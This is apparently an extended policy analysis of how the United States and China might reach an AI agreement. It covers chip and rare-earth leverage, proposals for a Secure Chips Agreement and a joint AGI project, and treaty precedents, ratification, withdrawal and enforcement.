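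Beijing suspended the October measures after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). But exporters still need licences for the original seven metals, including two critical for magnets in missiles and electric vehicles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China has separately suspended curbs on exports of other minerals to the United States, such as gallium and germanium, until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

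Each power can thus deprive the other of something it needs, but doing so encourages the other to find substitutes. After China interrupted rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japanese companies and their government invested in mines elsewhere and redesigned products to use less of the materials. The United States can probably replace Chinese refining sooner than China can match Nvidia. Refining pollutes and is unprofitable at Chinese prices, but a rich country can pay for it, whereas making the best chips requires skills and machines that China does not yet have.

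### The Secure Chips Agreement

Some proposals would use the supply of chips to enforce rules on AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty provision that restricts nuclear exports to states without IAEA safeguards.

Each government would first require its own developers to notify it before a frontier training run, assess the risks, protect the model from theft and let outsiders test it. Large data centres would report how customers used their chips. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check whether each country met them. Members of the agreement would then sell advanced chips in large quantities only to countries that passed. A country that failed could regain access by correcting the problem.

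The members would also need to know where the chips were. They would give each advanced chip a unique number and record every transfer in a register, starting with reports from six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Auditors would make random visits to factories and data centres to compare the chips there with the register. Later generations of chips would have controls built in.

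| On-chip feature | How it works | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply, which takes longer over a greater distance | Detecting smuggled chips |
| Networking limit | The chip exchanges data with other chips too slowly for a large training run | Selling to buyers whom members do not fully trust |
| Remote licence | The chip slows down or stops unless it keeps receiving a signed certificate | Disabling chips after a sale |
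| Joint approval | The chips start a large training run only after several parties sign | Giving each party a veto over the run |

Belfield thinks this leverage would last because chips go out of date quickly, so a country that left with a large stockpile could not stay at the frontier for long. The agreement would also need only a few founding members, since companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the supply chain.

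The threat of losing access to chips would work best on a country like the United Arab Emirates, which imports its advanced chips. It would be weaker against China, which can fall back on Huawei and has stayed close to the frontier with far less compute. Belfield expects the agency to start without China, but argues that the agreement would be less hostile than the present controls because it would offer Beijing a way to get them relaxed. The agreement offers little to the United States, which already has the chips. In principle, Taiwan and the Netherlands could cut off an American government that broke the rules, but both rely on Washington for their defence.

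China would also object to some features built into the chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. Beijing is unlikely to buy chips that Washington could switch off remotely. A networking limit might be more acceptable because it needs no signal from abroad. Chips with this limit could run finished models for Chinese hospitals and companies without making a large training run much easier, so the reward would do less to speed up the race.

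### Benefits without membership

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" would reward non-members in good standing with cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI-related products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate the non-members' sovereignty. Countries that kept training frontier models would lose these benefits.

The project would reserve 10 per cent of its equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half divided by population. China has about 17 per cent of the world's people, so it would get just under 1 per cent of the project. In the earlier illustration, China wanted about a third of the benefits of AI before it would give up racing. Free shares would fall far short of that, so access and trade would have to make up most of the difference.

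The promise on sovereignty could be the most valuable benefit if Chinese leaders believed the project would succeed, because the owner of the first AGI might be able to coerce everyone else. It would also be the hardest to rely on, because of the commitment problem Fearon describes.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes a similar mix of rewards and penalties for its agreement. Members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for beneficial work, and poorer members would get technical help. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to chips, and members would ban imports of AI services developed in those countries. The team argues that this pressure would work because most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both. This is a good argument about third countries, but it assumes that the two powers have already joined.

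### What each power would gain

Forethought lists many reasons for the United States to join. The first is money, since the eight other founders would pay $150 billion toward a trillion-dollar project and later investors would add more. Foreign researchers might be more willing to work on AGI if their own governments had a share in it, and American researchers might accept strict security more readily. The United States would also secure its supply of chips, because it would be at the front of TSMC's queue and suppliers would promise not to serve countries outside the rules. A shared project would also make it harder for anyone to concentrate power, though a president might not see that as a benefit.

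The list also includes threats that other countries could make. Allies could refuse to supply chips and lithography machines, sell them to China instead, close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on it. They could start a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI". Some countries might threaten to attack data centres. Forethought admits many of these threats look unlikely today but thinks governments would take greater risks if they believed AGI was close.

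Most of the rewards give the United States less reason to join than they seem to. American investors already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and Pax Silica offers Washington some security of supply without restricting American laboratories. Cutting off China's supply of chips would benefit the United States, but only while China stayed outside the institution or broke its rules. If both countries joined, the main American gain would have to be limits on Chinese AI training, verified by inspection.

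China could offer a reliable supply of rare earths, which the United States lacks, in exchange for American chips. But the two governments can make that trade without an AI institution, and under their truce they already exchange lower tariffs and relaxed export controls. Such trade would encourage membership only if some of it depended on joining and accepting inspections, and both governments might prefer to keep it separate from the institution.

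China may prefer modern chipmaking machines to finished chips as a reward, because the machines would help its companies make their own chips for years. Washington would be very reluctant to sell them for the same reason. High-bandwidth memory could be a compromise. Chinese companies could put it into domestic chips, which would suit Beijing's policy, but they would depend on regular deliveries that the United States could stop. American negotiators would still have to accept that the memory would help Huawei grow.

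### Trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how trade restrictions can bring in reluctant countries. From 1990, members banned imports of the main chemicals from non-members. They later banned exports of the chemicals to non-members and imports of goods that contained them, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the bans by proving that it followed the treaty's rules, much like a country in good standing under Forethought's plan.

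As more countries joined, the market left to outsiders shrank. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join but followed the rules, which protected its exports. Every UN member state eventually ratified the treaty.

The restrictions alone did not bring in China and India, which refused to join until richer members agreed to help pay for the change. In 1990 the members created a fund with $160 million for its first three years and promised another $80 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both also had ten extra years to phase out the chemicals. These were special terms for two large countries whose growing production could have undone everyone else's efforts.

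The United States already wanted the Montreal Protocol, an advantage that an AI institution would lack. American officials expected the benefits of protecting the ozone layer to exceed the costs several times over, and American companies were developing substitutes for the banned chemicals. The treaty therefore included the largest market from the beginning and could use it to put pressure on other countries. No group of countries could put similar pressure on the United States and China together. If only the United States joined an AI institution, its coalition could restrict trade with China. But the United States already withholds its best chips from China, and China has continued to compete.

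### What China accepted to enter the WTO

China took fifteen years to negotiate its entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) and accepted stricter terms than the existing members had. For twelve years after it joined, other members could restrict a surge of Chinese imports more easily than a surge from anyone else, and for fifteen years they could calculate anti-dumping duties by methods that usually produced higher tariffs on Chinese goods. WTO committees reviewed China's compliance every year for eight years, with a final review after ten. China also had to abolish taxes on most of its exports, although the WTO's general rules allow such taxes.

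In return for its concessions, China got secure access to foreign markets. The United States had been renewing China's normal tariff treatment one year at a time, but Congress made it permanent once China joined the World Trade Organization. Chinese exports grew more than fivefold between 2001 and 2008. Premier Zhu Rongji also wanted foreign competition to force reforms on state companies, so some of the concessions were changes he was seeking anyway.

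The stricter terms changed Chinese policy. In 2014 WTO judges ruled against China's export quotas and taxes on rare earths, partly because China had made a special promise on export taxes, and China removed both the following year. Beijing will therefore accept unequal obligations, annual reviews and even a ruling about a strategic material if the reward is large enough. But the WTO did not inspect military sites or limit how powerful China could become, and the main reward for joining made China richer and stronger.

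Access to markets might also work as an inducement for AI. Several Western governments have banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's services from official devices, and American chatbots are not openly available in China. Members of an institution could promise to admit any AI service that passed common safety tests, which would gain companies in both countries new customers. But China would be very unlikely to give up control over what chatbots tell its citizens, and Western governments would still worry about where users' data went.

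### Releasing chips in stages

Once the United States has delivered chips, it cannot easily take them back. They will work for years, and a model trained on them will remain even if China later expels the inspectors. Washington would lose its leverage before it knew whether Beijing would keep its side of the bargain. Many American officials think this happened when China joined the WTO. In 2018 the US Trade Representative told Congress that it had been a mistake to support China's entry on terms that failed to open its economy.

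The usual reply is that the United States could deliver chips in small batches and stop if inspectors reported a violation. The January rule already contains much of what this would require, including a cap on volume, laboratory tests and a separate decision on each licence. The institution could add a condition that China admit inspectors before each delivery.

Chip deliveries would deter China from cheating only if it stood to lose enough future deliveries. Suppose each quarter's chips are worth 10 to China and the burden of keeping its promises is 6, for a net gain of 4 a quarter. If China takes one delivery and cheats, it saves 6 once but loses 4 in every later quarter. Cheating therefore leaves it worse off if it would forfeit at least two more deliveries. If Chinese chips improve until a delivery is worth only 7, the net gain falls to 1 a quarter, and at least seven later deliveries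 would have to depend on compliance. The schedule also should not have a known final delivery, because China could take that delivery and cheat without losing any later ones. All of this assumes that inspectors would discover cheating within the quarter.

The United States and China already make concessions that expire. In November 2025 the United States suspended an export rule for one year (Federal Register, 2025), and China suspended its new rare-earth controls for about the same period. Each could let its restrictions return if the other broke the truce. On 9 November 2026 both governments formalised a two-month extension, according to *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

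Chips are a weaker inducement for China if the deliveries can be stopped. A company cannot plan a large data centre around chips that may stop arriving next quarter, and Beijing kept most of the H200s out partly to avoid depending on US supply. China would have more confidence in the deliveries if it could withhold something in return, so it could issue mineral export licences on the same timetable as the chip deliveries.

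The two sides could also leave the chips in a third country. The institution could run a data centre there and rent computing power to Chinese companies as long as China met its obligations. If China broke them, the operator could end the companies' access the same day, and China would not have any of the chips. The United States would have to make an exception to its November rule on renting computing power. China would want a guarantee that the operator could not read its companies' data or cut them off on American orders alone.

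## Ratification, withdrawal and whether a promise would last

Even if a bargain satisfied both Trump and Xi, their countries might not take part. Thirty-four American senators can block a treaty that the president has signed, and a later president can withdraw from one that the Senate has approved. Trump's term ends in January 2029. Xi has no term limit and China's parliament does not vote against him, but he is 73, and foreigners have few ways to tell whether his officials or his successor would keep his promises. Each government will therefore give less weight to what the other offers, as Fearon's account of the commitment problem predicts.

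### Three American routes

An American president can bring the country into an international agreement in three ways.

| Route | Whose approval it needs | Example | How a later president can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators voting | Chemical Weapons Convention | By giving notice, in practice without asking the Senate |
| Law passed by Congress | A majority in both houses, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Membership of the World Trade Organization | Probably by giving notice, but the law stays in force until Congress repeals it |
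| Executive agreement | The president alone | Paris Agreement on climate | By giving notice, as early as the first day in office |

No party has held 67 of the 100 Senate seats since 1967, so a treaty needs votes from both parties. The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 (Gelles and Friedman, 2026, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*) but would still need many Republicans to approve an AI treaty.

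An executive agreement avoids that obstacle but can do less. Trump's June order on frontier models relies on companies to volunteer, and a binding limit on private training runs would almost certainly require a law. A 1961 statute also bars the president from accepting militarily significant limits on the armed forces or armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress, and lawyers could argue for years about whether a frontier model is an armament. Executive agreements therefore suit hotlines, shared tests and pledges like the one on military decisions that Bessent described, all of which the next president could drop.

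Senate approval makes an agreement harder to enter but not much harder to leave. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, which the Senate had approved in 1955. Senators sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who has the power to end a treaty. Presidents have since left several arms control treaties on their own authority. In 2023 Congress passed a law barring the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. Nobody has tested that law in court. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI treaty, but China would have to guess whether it would stop a president from leaving.

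### The Law of the Sea

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is the best test of whether special terms can persuade the United States to join. The convention sets rules for shipping, fishing and minerals, and created the International Seabed Authority to manage mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. When governments finished the text in 1982, President Reagan accepted almost all of it but refused to sign because of the mining rules.

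Negotiators rewrote those rules in 1994. The new agreement removed limits on production and compulsory transfers of mining technology. It also ended member states' duty to fund a mine run by the Authority's own company.

The agreement reserves one of the 36 seats on the Authority's council for the United States without naming it. Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst betreffende de uitvoering van Deel XI van het Verdrag* (1994), the agreement as printed in the Dutch treaty series, gives the seat to the state that had the largest economy on the day the convention took effect, 16 November 1994, if that state wants it. The seat will stay reserved for the United States even if China's economy becomes the largest, whereas a seat under the IAEA's capability rule can pass to another country.

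The seat comes with considerable protection, though not a general veto. The council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can decide, unless a majority in any one of its four chambers objects. The American seat is in a chamber of four large consumers of minerals, so the United States would need the support of two of the other three to block such a decision. Mining regulations and amendments to the seabed rules require consensus, so it could block those alone. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2007) concluded that nobody could impose a substantive obligation or a budget on the United States without its consent.

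These terms persuaded other countries to join the convention. Most NATO members joined only after the 1994 agreement, and all except the United States and Turkey had joined by 2007. President Clinton signed the agreement in July 1994 and sent it with the convention to the Senate in October. A month later the Republicans won the Senate, and Jesse Helms, a firm opponent of the convention, became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and held no hearings on it.

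The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the Law of the Sea convention by 19 votes to 0 in 2004 and by 17 to 4 in 2007, when President George W. Bush was asking the Senate to approve it. The full Senate did not vote either time. The committee tried again in 2012, but by July, 34 Republican senators had said they opposed the convention, exactly enough to defeat it. The committee's page on the treaty, *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, still lists June 2012 as the date of the last action.

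The convention had powerful supporters in 2007, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, every living chief of naval operations, the Chamber of Commerce, the oil industry and the World Wildlife Fund. The committee listed five organisations that had written against it, most of them small conservative groups. But opponents needed only a third of the Senate to block it, and some senators cared strongly about keeping an international body from regulating American companies or collecting royalties from them. Few voters supported the convention strongly enough to vote against a senator who blocked it.

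The United States also had a good alternative to joining. Reagan had announced in 1983 that it would follow the convention's rules on navigation, and other countries mostly treated American ships accordingly. By staying out, it mainly lost the chance to mine under the Authority, which no company was yet ready to do commercially, so the reserved seat gave it influence over an industry that barely existed. In 1996, with Helms still chairman, the Senate approved a related agreement on fish stocks, which countries could join without joining the convention, as the Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Agreements Under the United Nations Convention* explains. That agreement protected an existing American industry and had nothing to do with the Authority.

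By January 2025 the convention had 170 parties, according to a resolution in the U.S. Congress that urged the Senate to approve it. The United States can observe the Authority's meetings but cannot vote or obtain a mining contract, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes. China joined in 1996 and holds more of the Authority's exploration contracts than any other country.

Trump has since tried to make staying out more profitable. In April 2025 he ordered officials to speed up American licences for mining in international waters under a 1980 law (White House, *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources*, 2025). One stated aim was to counter China's influence over seabed minerals. China said the order violated international law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, expected a decision on its application by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals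 Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Conservation groups have sued over the government's handling of the application (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

Even this policy has met domestic resistance. In November the administration awarded its first seabed leases in American waters, after a company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, as Tomassoni (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*. A federal court halted the administration's Pacific plans because regulators had not assessed the risk to endangered species, according to Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026). A Chinese negotiator could also conclude that an American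 judge might one day halt something a president had promised under an AI agreement.

### Why the Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty

American negotiators helped write several agreements that the Senate then blocked, including the Law of the Sea Convention. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most useful exception, because it bans weapons that states had thought valuable and requires intrusive inspections.

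| Agreement | What the Senate did | Was the United States already doing what it required? | Immediate cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | Voted 49 to 35 in March 1920, seven short of two thirds | No | None |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate | Warned against its approach by 95 to 0 in July 1997 | No | None |
| Law of the Sea | Never voted | Mostly | No contracts from the Seabed Authority |
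| Chemical Weapons Convention | Approved it by 74 to 26 in April 1997 | Yes, it was destroying its own stockpile | Limits on chemical trade and no seat on the first council |

The League failed in the Senate partly because President Wilson would not compromise. The Republican leader, Henry Cabot Lodge, had attached reservations to the treaty, including one that let Congress decide whether American troops would defend another member. Wilson told Democrats to reject that version. Twenty-three Democrats voted against it, along with twelve Republicans who opposed the League in any form. If seven of those Democrats had voted the other way, the United States could have joined on Lodge's terms.

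The US Senate's 1997 climate vote is the clearest warning that special terms for China could prevent ratification. Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel proposed a resolution that the United States should not sign a climate agreement with new emissions limits for rich countries unless it also set new limits for developing countries in the same period. Five months later, negotiators adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set none for China or India. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate.

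The Senate has accepted some concessions, however. In 1988 it approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0, although the treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. The Senate might therefore accept a later deadline for China even if it would reject an exemption.

Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, so the convention mainly required other countries to do what the United States was doing anyway. A country that had not ratified by 29 April 1997, when the convention took effect, could not supply inspectors or sit on the first executive council. Members would later restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. American chemical companies estimated that these restrictions could cost them up to $600 million a year, and they lobbied for approval.

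Clinton accepted 28 conditions to win the last Senate votes for the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also helped secure ratification by writing to the Republican leader, Trent Lott, that he would be prepared to withdraw if members used the treaty to spread chemical weapons technology. One of the Senate's conditions barred inspectors from sending samples from American sites to laboratories abroad, which made the inspections less convincing to other countries. Senators would probably demand similar limits on what Chinese inspectors could read or copy in an American data centre, and Beijing could then demand the same limits for its own.

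An AI treaty would start in a worse position than the chemical weapons treaty did. American companies are racing to build frontier AI rather than dismantling it, and they would lose no sales if the Senate rejected the treaty. The strongest counterpart to the 1997 deadline would be to start inspections in China only after the Senate approved the treaty. That would give national security officials a reason to lobby for it, though the Navy's full support was not enough to get the Law of the Sea treaty through the Senate.

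### American withdrawals since 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement. In February 2025 he signed an order that ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council and began a review of every international organisation and treaty the country belonged to. He later announced that the country would also leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency.

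The review led to a White House memorandum on 7 January 2026, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). It covered 66 bodies, 31 of them part of the UN, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). Withdrawing from the UN bodies means ending American participation or funding, according to IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities*, and does not always mean a formal exit. In September the United States also left a European anti-corruption group it had belonged to since 2000. Lee (2026) reported in *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* that only Russia and Belarus had left before.

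Most of these bodies have little power, so leaving them had few consequences for Trump. The UN climate convention, which the Senate approved in 1992, is an exception. It is on the list of 66, according to Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*. The American exit is due to take effect in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin under the 1992 vote or would need a new one.

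Trump has kept the United States in the IMF and the UN Security Council, where it can block major decisions. This fits the idea that a veto helps keep a powerful state in. But those two bodies also serve American interests more than most of the ones he left, and he left the climate convention even though its consensus rule gave the United States something close to a veto.

### How China approves and keeps its promises

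Ratification is faster in China. Under the constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which has about 170 members, approves important treaties and can end them. It meets roughly every two months and decides by simple majority. Communist Party leaders make the real decision, and there is no public record of the committee voting down a treaty they wanted.

China's leadership can still use ratification to delay. China signed the UN covenant on civil and political rights in 1998 and the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, and has ratified neither. The United States has not ratified the test ban either, and the Senate rejected it in 1999.

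When both leaders want an agreement, the two countries can join it together. They deposited their ratifications of the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same day in April 1997, and they formally joined the Paris Agreement together in September 2016. China has stayed in the Paris Agreement, while the United States has left twice.

China's best-known refusal to accept an international ruling came in a case the Philippines brought against it in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China took no part, arguing that the dispute was really about sovereignty and sea boundaries, which the tribunal had no authority to decide. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. China declared the ruling null and void. That autumn, after relations with a new Philippine president improved, China let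 Filipino fishermen return to the waters around Scarborough Shoal, but its coast guard later drove many away again.

The United States has behaved similarly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. Washington had already withdrawn from the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. When American senators considered the Law of the Sea in 2007, they wanted each country to have the "exclusive right to determine" which of its activities were military and so exempt from judges' review. Both countries would probably reject an AI treaty that left such questions to outside judges.

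China's arms control record has improved since the early 1990s. After joining the NPT in 1992, it sold Pakistan magnets for uranium centrifuges at a site that international inspectors could not visit. It promised in 1996, under American pressure, not to help such sites again, and later tightened its export laws. It declared former chemical weapons plants and let inspectors verify their destruction. American officials have accused it of secret small-scale nuclear tests, which it denies. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with Washington to protest weapons sales to Taiwan, so it might also suspend cooperation on AI over an unrelated dispute.

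China has usually changed its rules after losing a trade case, but sometimes the change has made little difference. In 2012 World Trade Organization judges ruled against its restrictions on foreign payment card companies. China announced in 2013 that it had complied, but American Express could not process payments in Chinese currency until 2020, and Mastercard could not until 2024. The United States lost a case over online gambling to the small Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda in 2005 and has never complied.

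The closest precedent for an informal promise on AI dates from September 2015, when Xi and President Obama each said his government would not steal commercial secrets through hacking. The two governments did not agree on any inspectors or penalties. Security companies saw Chinese attacks fall for a year or two, although the decline had begun before the promise. By 2018 American officials said that China was breaking its promise.

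The United States has more often left agreements openly, while China has tended to stay in and dispute what they require. So China would benefit most from rules that slow an American exit, and the United States would benefit most from rules that expose Chinese evasion.

### Could Chinese regulators enforce a treaty?

Some treaty plans rely on national regulators that are independent of politicians. *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would have such regulators license large training runs and shut down dangerous ones. Critics doubt this could work in China, where regulators answer to the party. In 2003 China created a separate regulator for electricity, but the planning ministry kept control of prices, and the government abolished the regulator ten years later.

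Local officials in China are another weak point because they gain from growth and investment. Officials in a city with a successful AI laboratory might help it hide a forbidden training run. During China's clean-air campaign that began in 2013, officials in some provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. Compliance improved after Beijing sent its own inspectors, who bypassed the local authorities.

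Party control may also strengthen enforcement rather than weaken it. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling about $35 billion of shares two days before trading was due to begin. By contrast, an American regulator that tried to halt a training run would probably face a lawsuit within days. China's civil nuclear industry also has a good reputation for safety under regulators who work within ministries, and the IAEA inspects some of its sites.

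The independence of China's regulators therefore matters less than whether its leaders want the treaty to work. If they did, the regulators could probably enforce the rules against companies, especially with help from central inspectors. If Xi or a successor decided to cheat, no Chinese regulator would stop him. American courts, journalists and opposition politicians might expose a president who cheated, though perhaps not if it happened in a secret military programme. So foreign inspectors would have to expose cheating in China, while domestic critics might do part of that work in the United States.

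### The agencies that would run an agreement

Both governments would also need officials able to carry out whatever their leaders signed. Asia Society's mid-2026 study *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* finds an "expertise-authority gap" in each capital, where the people who know how to test frontier models are not the people who can give orders.

| Task | United States | China |
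|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI, through voluntary arrangements with companies | Several laboratories and institutes, linked in a network called CnAISDA that does no testing itself |
| Security | The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office | The ministries of state security and public security, and the military |
| Rules for companies | No single agency | The Cyberspace Administration, which registers AI services |
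| Talks with the other side | Treasury, with a possible role for the State Department | Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the foreign ministry |

CAISI is the natural American partner for technical talks, but it has little political protection. According to the Asia Society, the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026 because he had worked for the AI company Anthropic, and officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause publishing its evaluations. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024, so it has experience that an agreement on weapons risks would need. China's foreign ministry can speak at a conference but lacks the rank to direct the planning, security and military bodies that matter.

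The study attributes the end of the talks that began in Geneva in 2024 to this gap. Diplomats and White House staff led the talks without support from technical agencies, so nobody continued the work when the US administration changed. This is only part of the explanation, since Trump's advisers disagreed with Biden's about AI safety and might have ended the talks even if technical agencies had been involved. The September 2026 talks, led by economic officials, had a similar weakness.

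Asia Society expects one or two years of small steps, first on cyberattacks and biological misuse, that will not end in a single treaty. But a treaty can create the agencies it needs. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to name a national authority that deals with inspectors and other governments. China put its authority in what is now the industry ministry. In the United States, the State Department took the role, and the Commerce Department handles inspections at private companies. An AI agreement could also require national authorities, each with its own model testers and the legal power to enter data centres.

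### Making a promise harder to break

A *notice period* forces a departing government to wait. Under the Paris Agreement, no country could leave for the first four years, so Trump's first withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. Biden brought the United States back within four months. Trump's second withdrawal needed only one year's notice and took effect in January 2026.

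For AI, a year's notice would be longer than the present gap between American and Chinese models, so the country that stayed in could prepare. A notice period of more than four years would outlast a presidential term, and the Senate would be unlikely to approve it without an emergency exit, which most arms control treaties allow on three to six months' notice. A government could also use the notice period to prepare in secret, unless inspections continued until the last day. A determined state may also have little respect for the notice period, as North Korea showed. In 1993 it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, then suspended the notice one day before the three months ended. In 2003 it announced that it needed to wait only one more day.

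Each power could also hand over a deposit that it would lose if it left early or was caught cheating. Suppose that cheating would be worth $100 billion to a government and inspectors would have a 50 per cent chance of catching it. The deposit would have to exceed $200 billion, because a government that cheated would lose only half of it on average. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed $500 billion. But no deposit could match the value that some leaders place on being first to superintelligence.

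Someone would also have to hold the deposits. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and China would worry that a Western custodian might do the same in a crisis over Taiwan. If one country's forfeited deposit went to the other, the other would have a reason to make false accusations. A neutral holder that returned the money in yearly instalments would reduce both problems, but Congress would have to vote for the American share.

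*Gradual steps* limit how much either side loses if the other stops. The two governments could first compare test methods, then report large training runs, and then admit inspectors to a few data centres, before the Senate considered a treaty. Both presidents could take the early steps on their own authority. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev did something similar in the autumn of 1991, when each announced within days of the other that he would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Their pledges needed no ratification but included no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not fully carried out its pledges.

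AI may advance too fast for a gradual process. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, after four years of cautious steps developers would need only about one eightieth as much computing power to reach a given capability. The original limit on computing power could therefore be far too loose by the time the Senate voted on it. The new president who takes office in 2029 could also abandon the process before it reached the most important steps.

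*Independent checking* helps most against hidden breaches. Inspectors whom neither power controls could confirm that both were keeping their promises, and a new American president or Chinese leader could rely on that record instead of a predecessor's word. But checking does not stop a government from leaving openly. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, and Trump left the deal anyway in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's cameras.

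## Who joins first, and what other states would accept

Besides settling votes, inspections and chips, negotiators would have to decide which governments sign first. Early members write the rules, which later members must accept or bargain to change. Current proposals take four approaches to the order of joining.

| Who starts | When others enter | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Other states adopt the two powers' practices, then join their treaty | The two powers never get beyond talks |
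| The United States and its allies | China joins once the rules exist, or signs a separate agreement on inspections | China stays outside and keeps racing |
| Every state that wants to join | The United States joins if the body offers it something | The members never agree on binding limits |
| Each power on its own, at home | Never, because there is no institution to join | Neither power can confirm what the other has done |

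### Starting with the two powers

Scher and colleagues describe this route in six stages, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. First, the two presidents would issue a joint declaration ruling out certain uses of AI and promising not to be first to use it for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Next, officials would open secure channels, and each government would confidentially tell the other each year what its most consequential AI systems can do and where its data centres are. Each would also give notice of large training runs. Other governments could begin to make similar disclosures on the same forms.

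The two powers would lead negotiations on a training ban and a chip register only after that, while testing inspection methods on each other. The full treaty would take effect in the fourth stage. The last two stages are for working out how to build superintelligence safely and then building it.

By December 2026 the United States and China were between the first and second stages. They had a dialogue and a plan for an incident channel, but no common text on forbidden uses and no exchange of information about training runs. The next steps are much harder, because a training limit would restrict each country's most valuable companies, whereas a hotline requires almost no sacrifice from either president. The most likely failure is therefore that the two governments stop at the easy measures.

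On this route, both powers join at the start and all other states join later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the two powers paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That developer might be South Korean. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites the South Korean government's count of eight notable models from the country in 2025.

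The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented to a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. The drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble and set no end date. Other governments objected, and within months they had won an article on disarmament negotiations and a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue. Rivals can write a treaty together and persuade other states to join it, but those states will probably want changes.

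### Starting with an American-led group

Forethought proposes that a few democracies first agree among themselves so they can bargain with Washington as a bloc. The nine founders would then set up the joint AGI project and invite other countries, including China. Forethought prefers a small group because small groups can agree quickly, and a democratic one to keep authoritarian governments from sharing control of superintelligence.

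China could not count on being admitted. Under the draft treaty, a two-thirds vote can exclude an applicant even if it has offered to invest and obey the rules, and the founders hold 67 per cent of the votes. Forethought also wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that its lead is big enough for it to slow down at dangerous moments. China would see the larger runs long before it had any reason to believe the project would slow down.

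Belfield divides a similar allied project into five phases. The United States, its allies and private companies would agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance. They would use the chips to train a frontier model, testing it throughout. If that went well, they would build a larger cluster for each new generation, every year or two. Chipmakers would then sell their best products to the project first, pushing private developers to join it or settle for smaller models.

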